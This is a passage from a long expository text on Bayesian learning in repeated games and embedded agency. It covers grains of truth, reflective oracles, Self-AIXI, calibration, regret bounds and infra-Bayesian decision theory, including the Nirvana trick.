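Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and cares less about later rounds than earlier ones. She starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

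The theorem requires each player to give some positive probability, called a *grain of truth*, to the strategies that the others actually use. Even a small grain limits how long a player's forecasts can stay bad. If she gives the true strategy a prior probability of $w$, she gives any sequence of moves at least $w$ times its true probability. Her total error over all rounds, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, therefore averages at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 6.9 for $w = 1/1000$. If her opponent plays heads 80% of the time and she forecasts 50%, her error in that round is 0.19, so she can make a mistake of this size in only about 36 rounds on average. Once every player's forecasts are nearly right, each is playing a best response to nearly true beliefs.

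The difficulty is finding beliefs that meet the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which this is easy. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other has chosen a round $t$ (possibly "never") and will cooperate until that round or until someone defects, then defect forever. A player with this belief does best with a strategy of the same kind. After any defection, she expects the other player to keep defecting, so she should defect too. Before that, she only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

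The example no longer works if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After a defection, a player might then want to cooperate again to see whether her opponent will follow, and none of the strategies they consider does that.

In other games, the players' best responses contradict even the simplest beliefs. In *matching pennies*, Eva and Otto each show heads or tails. Eva wins if the coins match, and Otto wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows the same side every round, but doesn't know which. After one round, each is certain what the other will show next. If both showed heads, Eva expects heads again and shows heads, while Otto expects heads and switches to tails. Whatever they show in the first round, the loser switches in the second. The winner gave this a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule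 doesn't determine what the winner should believe next.

If Eva added Otto's actual strategy to those she considers, her beliefs would change, and therefore so would her best response. Otto would then have to add her new strategy, which would change his best response, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this process is not guaranteed to end. Considering every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no belief can give each a positive probability. The players need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Such a class is another fixed point, and finding a large one is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

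### Why predicting and optimising conflict

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that Eva and Otto's trouble is typical. In many repeated games, if players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each picks a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. The result covers games like matching pennies, where no move is always at least as good as the alternatives and a player does better if she sees her opponent's move than if he sees hers. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together in such a game:

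1. *Learnability:* each player learns to predict the other's moves, whichever strategy in the class the other is using.
2. *Caution and symmetry:* if the class contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
3. *Purity:* for every strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one in the class that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
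4. *Consistency:* each player has a strategy in the class that is at least nearly a best response to her beliefs.

The core of the argument is easiest to see in matching pennies. By consistency, the class contains a strategy that is nearly best for Eva. Suppose first that it is deterministic, and call it $s$. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy "show whichever side $s$ would not show". If Otto uses this strategy, Eva loses every round with $s$. But by learnability she comes to predict his moves, and a player who can predict them can win every round. So $s$ isn't close to a best response after all.

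If Eva's strategy randomises, then by purity there is a deterministic $s$ whose moves she makes with at least some fixed probability. Otto can play against that $s$, and Eva keeps losing some fixed share of rounds that she could have won. The opponent in this proof is a reversing predictor simple enough that Eva should have considered it.

The impossibility result does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the better move in a single round. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a large class of repeated games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion requires only that players can learn *optimal* play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker condition is consistent in some of the same games, including coordination games. It helps Eva and Otto less,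 because they have opposite interests.

Neither Eva nor Otto can exploit a fair coin, but an agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to let a coin toss decide only if both sides are worth exactly the same to it. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies players who aren't sure of each other's payoffs. Suppose each player receives a small random bonus that the other can't see, and Eva's raises her payoff for matching on heads from 1 to 1.03. She is indifferent only if she thinks Otto shows heads with probability $1/2.03$, or about 0.4926. With any other belief, she shows one side for certain. If the bonus can be any real number in some range, the probability that it makes her indifferent, given her belief, is zero.

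So Eva plays deterministically. If Otto learns to predict her, he shows the opposite side, which makes her prediction of him false. If she then learns to predict him, she changes her move, which makes his prediction false. Foster and Young conclude that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

### An oracle that may answer at random

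A solution has to make Eva and Otto exactly indifferent, even though neither is trying to be. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle for questions about machines that can themselves consult that oracle. A machine here is a program that may toss coins and that outputs 0 or 1. Given a machine $M$ and a fraction $p$, the oracle $O$ returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" to the question "Does $M$ output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?" It is *reflective* if

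$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ for certain}$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ for certain}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either answer, or choose one at random.

This freedom deals with a machine that asks about itself and does the opposite. Let $M$ ask whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, and output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability $r$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. There are three cases:

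1. If $1 - r$ is greater than one half, the oracle must say yes for certain. Then $r$ is 1 and $M$ never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If $1 - r$ is less than one half, the oracle must say no for certain. Then $r$ is 0 and $M$ always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. If $1 - r$ is exactly one half, the oracle may say yes half the time, and everything is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. Annie did not have this option when she needed a credence in a sentence about that credence.

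Suppose the machine tries to detect whether the oracle is answering at random by asking the same question twice, then outputs 0 if both answers are yes and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability $1 - r^2$. By the same reasoning, this must be exactly one half, so the oracle says yes with probability about 0.71. If the two answers differ, the machine can infer that its probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold, but the oracle's probabilities already account for whatever it does with this information.

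A fixed-point theorem guarantees that reflective oracles exist. If the oracle couldn't answer randomly, its reply would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and a machine could do the opposite of the reply on either side of the jump. Random answers allow probabilities between 0 and 1, as mixed strategies did for the man in Damascus.

### Agents that consult the oracle

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions in a world that contains other agents like itself. It can't just simulate them, because they might be simulating it, and neither simulation would finish. Suppose it has two actions, worth $u_0$ and $u_1$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine that outputs 1 with probability

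$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

This is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the two actions are worth the same, the answer may be random, but then either action is fine.

When Eva and Otto both decide in this way, Otto cannot be more likely to show heads than tails. If he were, Eva would always show heads, he would respond by always showing tails, and the oracle's answer to her would have been wrong. He cannot be more likely to show tails either, for the same reason. So Otto must show each side half the time, and by the same argument so must Eva. Neither intends to randomise, but the oracle's answers to them are random because it has no other consistent way to answer.

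Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. This also bears on the man in Damascus, who had no reason to keep to his mixture. Suppose he consults the oracle and Death predicts him by running the same program. The oracle answers each call independently, so Death's draw is separate from the man's. The oracle must then send him to Aleppo with the ratifiable probability of 0.45. He doesn't go with the slightly better probability of 0.475, because these agents follow causal decision theory.

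### A class that contains its own best responses

So far, the agents know what program everyone is running. Leike and colleagues used the oracle to build a class for agents that have to learn this. They fix one reflective oracle and take all the environments that a machine with access to it could simulate. Some machines never finish and so leave part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the missing part to the possible outputs, and does so consistently for everyone who asks. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this class, meaning that it plays a best response to a prior over the whole class, belongs to the class itself for two reasons:

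1. *A machine can make its forecasts.* It averages the forecasts of all the machines on the list, with the oracle filling in whatever is missing.
2. *A machine can make its choices.* It can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but it might never discover whether two values are exactly equal or just very close. By asking the oracle which is greater, it gets an answer in either case.

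AIXI's class of worlds contains AIXI's forecasts but not its choices. The new class contains both, along with every computable strategy, so an agent can consider every world in the class and still give positive probability to meeting another agent as capable as itself.

The class avoids Nachbar's result because it violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy $S$ that works through a list of all the machines. In round $t$, $S$ asks the oracle what machine $t$ would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, say as machine 50. In round 50, $S$ makes a move that machine 50 never makes. So no deterministic strategy in the class can stay within the moves that $S$ might make.

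Foster and Young's argument requires bonuses that can be any real number, while here the payoffs must be computable, so there are only countably many possibilities. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle influences the agents' exact credences, because it determines how the missing probability is assigned, and so it can make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Whether this answers Foster and Young is partly a matter of taste. Real payoffs may well vary continuously, and an oracle that adjusts people's beliefs until they are exactly indifferent isn't a realistic account of how people become unpredictable.

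The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to these agents immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say it neither fully formulated nor proved this claim, and they supply a proof. If players know which game they are repeating and spread their beliefs over the whole class, their play eventually comes close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The earlier paper had assumed that players know the others are Bayesian, but they don't need to. If Eva and Otto care little about future rounds, they end up showing each side about half the time.

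### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues imagine two agents, again called Eva and Otto here, who play matching pennies without knowing it. Eva repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and Otto always shows heads, so Eva wins two thirds of the rounds. Eva could win every round by always showing heads, and Otto could win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. But each starts out almost certain that any departure from the current routine would earn a reward of 0 forever. Since each already earns something, neither ever takes the risk.

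Both agents consider every environment in the class, including the true one, and optimise. Their forecasts of what happens while they keep to their routines become accurate. But like the woman who kept betting on green, they never find out what else they could do. Leike and colleagues therefore conclude that, without further restrictions on the prior, no useful convergence result holds for Bayesian agents in unknown games.

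Their remedy is Thompson sampling, the method used by the firm that kept switching between two false models of demand. The agent picks an environment and acts for many rounds as if it were the true one, so it tries things that a Bayes-optimal agent would consider too risky. If every agent does this, the probability that each agent's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game with any number of players. These agents do better than the firm because the true environment is in the class they consider.

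Even with this guarantee, the agents don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so they may respond badly if one does. A best response also only means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position. If some departure really does lead to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that has tried it counts as playing a best response whatever it does next, because it can no longer change its reward.

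### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent in this class can give positive probability to worlds that contain its equal, but it still treats its own strategy as outside the world. It chooses its actions but doesn't predict them. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts them. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as AIXI does, and another mixture $\zeta$ over the strategies it might be following. It picks the action that would be best now if $\zeta$ described its later actions, instead of planning all its future moves.

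This resembles the program that avoided starting with a diamond because it expected to play badly later. If Self-AIXI began that game expecting to choose at random, it would value starting with a diamond at 1/4 and starting with a heart at 1/2, and would pick the heart. It can do better if it learns from its past choices that it tends to choose whatever looks best, and expects to keep doing so. Catt and colleagues found conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. But their result requires Self-AIXI's actual strategy to be among those in $\zeta$, and they didn't construct a class that meets this condition.

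Wyeth and colleagues show that if $\zeta$ covers all the strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can follow, those strategies include Self-AIXI's own. The convergence result also needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of strategies and environments, so the proof remains incomplete.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own choices tell it nothing about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agent's models are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent has a mixture $\rho$ over universes and updates it on everything, including what it does itself. If it has seen the history $h$ and then takes action $a$, the weight of universe $\lambda$ becomes

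$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Universes that predicted the action gain weight, and those that didn't lose it.

To choose a strategy, the agent scores each action by the observations it would expect after updating on that action. Suppose it is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with an agent that may be a copy of itself, and adding up the weights of its universes gives these probabilities.

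| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 1.6. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.2, and defecting is worth $3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, so the agent cooperates. If it had not treated its own action as evidence, it would have given the other player a one-half chance of cooperating in either case. Defecting would then be worth 2 and cooperating 1, so it would defect.

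This is evidential decision theory, as Meulemans and colleagues state. They chose it over causal decision theory because it makes cooperation possible between similar agents, and because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities of this sort. Like Hoang's Emma, the agent must give every action a positive probability. The standard objection to evidential decision theory also applies, since a universe may link the agent's actions to an inherited disease as easily as to another agent's choice.

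Meulemans and colleagues argue that there is a principled reason to assume a link between similar agents. If shorter programs get more weight, a universe with two copies of one agent gets far more weight than a universe with two unrelated agents, because its program has to describe the agent only once. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about its environment. This result describes what someone with that prior would expect before seeing any evidence, so whether two particular agents are similar is still a factual question.

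For such an agent to have a grain of truth, its universes must include some where other agents predict it in the same way. Reflective oracles can provide this too, but Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. A reflective oracle answers yes-or-no questions about the output of machines, whereas the inductor makes forecasts that the programs in its class can call on. It must predict these programs well even when their behaviour depends on its predictions, which again requires a fixed point, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that one exists.

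Agents with a grain of truth then approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the strategies are best responses given how similar the agents really are. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions, because the subjective version, like a self-confirming equilibrium, can rest on false beliefs about actions the agents never take. An agent that always cooperates never sees what its partner would do if the agent itself defected, so it may keep cooperating because it believes in a similarity that doesn't exist.

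### The price of consistency

Reflective oracles aren't unique. A machine can ask its oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes to this question is consistent with the machine's behavior, and so is one that always answers no or one that tosses a fair coin. The copying predictor has the same problem, and the agent can't choose which oracle it has.

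The choice of oracle can greatly affect the agents' payoffs. Suppose two agents each pick left or right. If both pick left, they get 10 each. If both pick right, they get 1 each, and if they pick differently, they get nothing. One reflective oracle makes both pick left and another makes both pick right. A third makes each pick left with probability 1/11, for an average payoff of about 0.91. In all three cases the agents' beliefs about each other are true and each is playing a best response, but only the first oracle gets them 10 each. An agent using FixDT would look for the best of these fixed points, but here the oracle has already determined which one the agents reach.

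The agents must also share an oracle. If one agent used an oracle that sends both agents left and the other used one that sends both right, each would be sure of a match, but they would pick differently and get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, but they suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

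No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could run that program to calculate how likely the oracle is to answer yes to a question about that machine, and then do the opposite for certain. This is the contradiction that random answers were supposed to prevent. However, Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers. Their program answers the first few questions roughly and checks these answers by running the machines for a limited time. It then adds more questions and more precision, and backtracks whenever it can't extend its current answers.

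But nobody watching the program can tell how close its current guesses are. An agent that stops it and acts on the result is an ordinary computable agent, and an opponent with enough computing time can work out what it predicts and do something else. Any agent someone could build will therefore leave out some worlds it might be in, which is why infra-Bayesian methods don't require the true world to be among the agent's models.

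## Guarantees without a single trusted model

An agent whose models are all incomplete may still be able to guarantee that it will do reasonably well. The simplest guarantees concern repeated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning and learns every evening whether it rained. She makes no assumptions about the weather, not even that it is independent of her forecasts.

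She can't learn every possible pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's search for a correct rule for learning from evidence. His argument, like the proof that no program can compute AIXI's forecasts, uses a program that always produces the outcome forecast to be less likely.

A more modest aim for a forecaster is to be well calibrated, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic rule is well calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. In Dawid's example, it rains on every day when her forecast is below 50% and on no other day, so all her forecasts are off by at least 50 percentage points.

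Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This certainty comes from her own model, which gives probability zero to weather that keeps her forecasts miscalibrated. The philosopher Gordon Belot criticised a similar kind of confidence in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He argued that, for many open-minded priors, the data sequences on which a Bayesian never converges to the truth are typical in the topological sense. Roughly, whatever data she has seen so far, later data can always mislead her again, yet she must be certain that they won't keep doing so.

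A Bayesian can reply in two ways, though neither helps the forecaster cope with Dawid's weather. The first reply is that this sense of "typical" is strange, since by the same standard a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads. The second, from Adam Elga (2016), is that the certainty depends on a rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, which a Bayesian may reject.

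### Randomised forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated against any weather if she randomises, as long as the weather can't depend on the result of that day's random draw. A simple method, close to one that Foster published in 1999, shows why.

The forecaster uses only a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1. For each forecast she keeps a tally, which is the number of rainy days among the days she used it, minus the number it implied. If she has forecast 0.4 on 20 days and it rained on 14 of them, the tally for 0.4 is $14 - 8 = 6$. If she has forecast 0.5 on 20 days and it rained on 7, the tally for 0.5 is $7 - 10 = -3$.

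The tally for a forecast of 0 can never be negative, and the tally for a forecast of 1 can never be positive. So if no forecast has a tally of zero, there must be two neighbouring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. If some forecast does have a tally of zero, she uses it. Otherwise she chooses between the two neighbours at random, giving more probability to the one with the smaller error. In the example, she forecasts 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.

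The squares of these two tallies add up to 45. The expected sum rises to about 45.7 if it rains and about 45.6 if it stays dry. Rain makes one tally worse and the other better, and her probabilities make the two effects nearly cancel. If she had been certain to forecast 0.4, rain would have raised the sum to 52.6. Because the sum grows slowly whether or not it rains, her average error stays small, and she can make it as small as she likes by using a finer list of forecasts.

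A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so calibration is a weak guarantee. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone pick a dry day.

### Regret

Agents usually care more about their payoffs than about calibration. In repeated prediction, *regret* usually means how much more the agent would have earned by following the best single expert in every round. An expert is a source of advice, and may be as simple as the rule "always guess 0".

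*Hedge*, a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, follows each expert with a probability that shrinks with the expert's mistakes. If expert $i$ has made $m_i$ mistakes so far,

$$P(\text{follow } i) = \frac{e^{-\eta m_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta m_j}}$$

With a suitable $\eta$, an agent that chooses among $N$ experts for $T$ rounds makes on average at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln N}$$

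more mistakes than the best expert. For 10,000 rounds and two experts, this is about 59. The corresponding $\eta$ is about 0.024, so each mistake lowers an expert's weight by only about 2.3%.

Suppose the agent guesses bits against the reversing predictor for 10,000 rounds, and its experts are "always 0" and "always 1". One of these experts is wrong at most 5,000 times, whatever the bits are. With Hedge, the agent therefore makes at most about 5,059 mistakes on average, although it has no model of the predictor. A deterministic learner could be wrong every time. The bound holds only if the predictor can't see the current coin toss. If it can, Hedge may also be wrong every time.

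### Opponents that respond to past moves

Regret in this sense compares the agent's payoff with what another choice would have earned *against the same sequence of events*. This makes sense for the weather, but less so for an opponent that reacts to what the agent does. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs as before. If the agent always defects, it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102. If it always cooperates, it earns 200.

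| Strategy | Payoff | Best single move against the opponent's actual moves | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 102 | Defect, for 102 | 0 | 98 |
| Always cooperate | 200 | Defect, for 300 | 100 | 0 |

By the ordinary measure, the agent that earned 102 has no regret, while the one that earned 200 should have defected. But defecting would not have earned it 300, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

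A learner with low ordinary regret will therefore play badly here. Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating against either move, so each round of cooperation adds 1 to the learner's regret compared with always defecting. Since payoffs range from 0 to 3, Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 rounds is three times 59, or about 177, so Hedge cooperates in at most about 177 rounds on average. Its total payoff is little more than 10,000, whereas always cooperating would have yielded 20,000.

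In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed *policy regret*, which takes the opponent's reaction into account. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ after the moves $a_1$ to $a_t$. Then

$$\text{Policy regret} = \max_a \sum_t r_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_t r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The comparison is now with what the agent would have earned if it had made the same move from the start and the opponent had responded to that. In the example, the agent that always defects has a policy regret of 98. (The formula considers only constant moves. The best strategy overall is to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, which earns 201.)

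Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent might punish a particular first move forever, and the learner can't know in advance which move that is. But if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the learner can repeat each move for a long block. Tit-for-tat, for example, remembers one round, so in a block of ten only its first response depends on the previous block. The learner then sees what each move leads to when repeated, and its policy regret per round shrinks to zero over time.

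### Credal sets

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose world may be too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing it in 2020. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), describes the theory as motivated mainly by agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

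The theory builds on *credal sets*, which are sets of probability distributions that contain every blend of their members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces them with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays \$100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn is the chosen color. People usually value bets on red and black from the second urn equally, but they value both less than a bet on the first urn. No single distribution explains this, because red and black in the second urn would need equal probabilities below 1/2, and the two must add up to 1. But suppose someone considers every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 in the second urn and values each bet by its worst case. Either bet on the second urn is then worth \$40, and either bet on the first is worth \$50.

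An agent with a credal set $C$ chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected utility:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_\sigma \min_{\mu \in C} \mathbb{E}_\mu[u(\sigma)]$$

This is also what an agent does if it believes the world is one of the worst for its own policy. The rule gives the agent a reason to randomise. Suppose its credal set for a bit contains every probability of 0 from 0.3 to 0.8. Always guessing 0 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.3, and always guessing 1 guarantees 0.2. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers the toss, which an agent with a single distribution for the bit never does.

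A credal set can also describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights. It assumes that residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which it has to learn, but assumes nothing about how they divide these trips between the beach and the cinema. The division may depend on the weather, which films are showing, or the lights themselves. The algorithm looks for settings that keep waiting times low even for the worst division.

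### What worst-case choice guarantees

Each hypothesis $M$ in this theory gives a credal set $M(a)$ for every action $a$. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allow nature to pick any distribution from the set in each round, and to base its pick on everything that has happened so far. The hypothesis is true as long as nature stays within the set. The most that an agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew $M$ is

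$$V(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

where $r$ is the reward. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of $V(M)$ per round. If the agent keeps this low for every hypothesis it considers, its average reward will approach or exceed $V(M)$ for every hypothesis that is true. Several may be true at once, and the agent gets the benefit of the best of them.

Suppose an agent can guess a bit or sit out for a reward of 0.4. It considers two hypotheses: "sitting out gives 0.4, and guessing may give anything" and "guessing 0 gives at least 0.9 on average". If an adversary sets the bits, only the first is guaranteed to be true, and the agent will get at least about 0.4. If guessing 0 does give 0.9, both are true, and the agent will get about 0.9. The earlier agent, whose two models of the bit were both false, kept guessing for a reward of 0.2 when it could have sat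 out for 0.4.

This guarantee still requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. That is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, since the hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed. But a hypothesis that leaves too much open guarantees little. For example, the hypothesis that guessing could yield any reward guarantees nothing to an agent that has to guess.

The same applies to the game against tit-for-tat. If the agent describes each round separately and assumes nothing about its opponent, it can guarantee at most 1 per round, by defecting. To do better, it needs a hypothesis about how the opponent reacts. Appel and Kosoy's framework allows this if the game comes in episodes, because an "action" can then be a strategy for a whole episode. The agent could learn over many episodes that always cooperating earns 200 per episode.

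Kosoy proved that when the credal sets depend on the unknown facts in a suitably linear way, regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. In the traffic example, regret per day therefore shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy tightened this bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class rather than to the square of that number. For agents that learn over many episodes with a limited number of states, the previous best bound grew with the number of episodes $T$ as $T^{2/3}$, while theirs grows as $\sqrt{T}$. With a million times as many episodes, the old bound is 10,000 times as high and the new one 1,000 times.

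These bounds concern how much experience an agent needs, but Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may still take impractically long to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses this problem. Under its definition, a learner is computationally efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its regret per round still shrinks at a reasonable rate.

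### The Nirvana trick

With worst-case choice alone, an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In its two hypotheses, "the predictor expects me to take one box" and "the predictor expects me to take both", the prediction is independent of the agent's policy. Infra-Bayesianism uses the *Nirvana trick* to link the prediction to the policy. If the agent ever does something that the predictor has ruled out under a hypothesis, the agent counts its reward under that hypothesis as infinite. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent ignores that hypothesis.

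| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | Infinite | \$1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent now takes one box. Only the cases where the prediction matches the policy affect its choice, so it scores each policy by what would happen if the predictor expected that policy. The same method works for any predictor of this sort, using a separate hypothesis for each policy the predictor might expect. For any policy the agent considers, the worst case is the hypothesis in which the predictor expects that policy. The agent therefore behaves as if it had a policy-dependent model, although none of its hypotheses depends on its policy.

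If an agent tosses a coin to choose between one box and two, it has a half chance of contradicting whichever prediction was made. Because contradicting a prediction earns infinite reward, the agent's expected reward is infinite under both predictions. The theory therefore considers only deterministic policies and treats any coin as part of the world. The agent may then have hypotheses about who can predict the coin, which is useful if Death can foresee how it will land.

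### Keeping track of what might have been

Infra-Bayesian agents also differ from evidential and causal ones in how they update on evidence. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for \$100. On heads, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100 = 4{,}950$ dollars. After the coin lands tails, an agent that updates in the usual way only stands to lose \$100, so it refuses.

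To avoid this conflict, an infra-Bayesian agent stores more than a probability distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* writes each element of its beliefs as a distribution $\mu$ with a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a reward function $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

When the agent observes something, it multiplies the weight by the probability of that observation and adds the expected reward from outcomes that didn't happen to the offset. After tails, under the hypothesis that the predictor expects payment, the weight is one half and the offset is \$5,000, so paying is worth $\tfrac12 \times (-100) + 5{,}000 = 4{,}950$. If the agent refuses, the Nirvana trick removes this hypothesis and leaves the one where the predictor expected a refusal, which is worth 0. So the agent pays, as it had planned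 to and as it would under updateless decision theory.

### Where the method departs from updateless choice

The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor provides the million only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the \$1,000 behind. An updateless agent leaves the \$1,000 and gets the million. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider the same rule, "take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't", but must also consider the hypothesis that the predictor expects it to take both boxes whether or not it sees the million. Under that hypothesis, the million isn't there, so an agent following the rule takes both boxes. This matches the prediction, so the Nirvana trick doesn't apply and the rule's worst case is \$1,000. Taking both boxes regardless has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better rule.

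The problem violates a condition called *pseudocausality*, which requires the world not to depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the million, but what it would do if it saw the million determines whether the million is there. Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition because the coin lands tails half the time.

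A small chance of error also restores it. If the predictor puts the wrong contents in the box 1% of the time, an agent that it expects to take both boxes sometimes sees the million. By then taking only one box, the agent contradicts the prediction and earns an infinite reward, and even a 1% chance of that has infinite expected value. The hypothesis that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes therefore no longer sets the worst case. Leaving the \$1,000 is now worth \$990,010 and taking both regardless is worth \$11,000, so the agent leaves the \$1,000.

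This works only if the reward for a contradiction exceeds every real prize. If a contradiction paid only \$1,001,000, the best real outcome, the better rule would be worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$ dollars under the false hypothesis, and the two rules would tie. For this reason, a version of the theory in which Nirvana gives only the maximum ordinary reward in every later round covers fewer problems, though it is mathematically neater.

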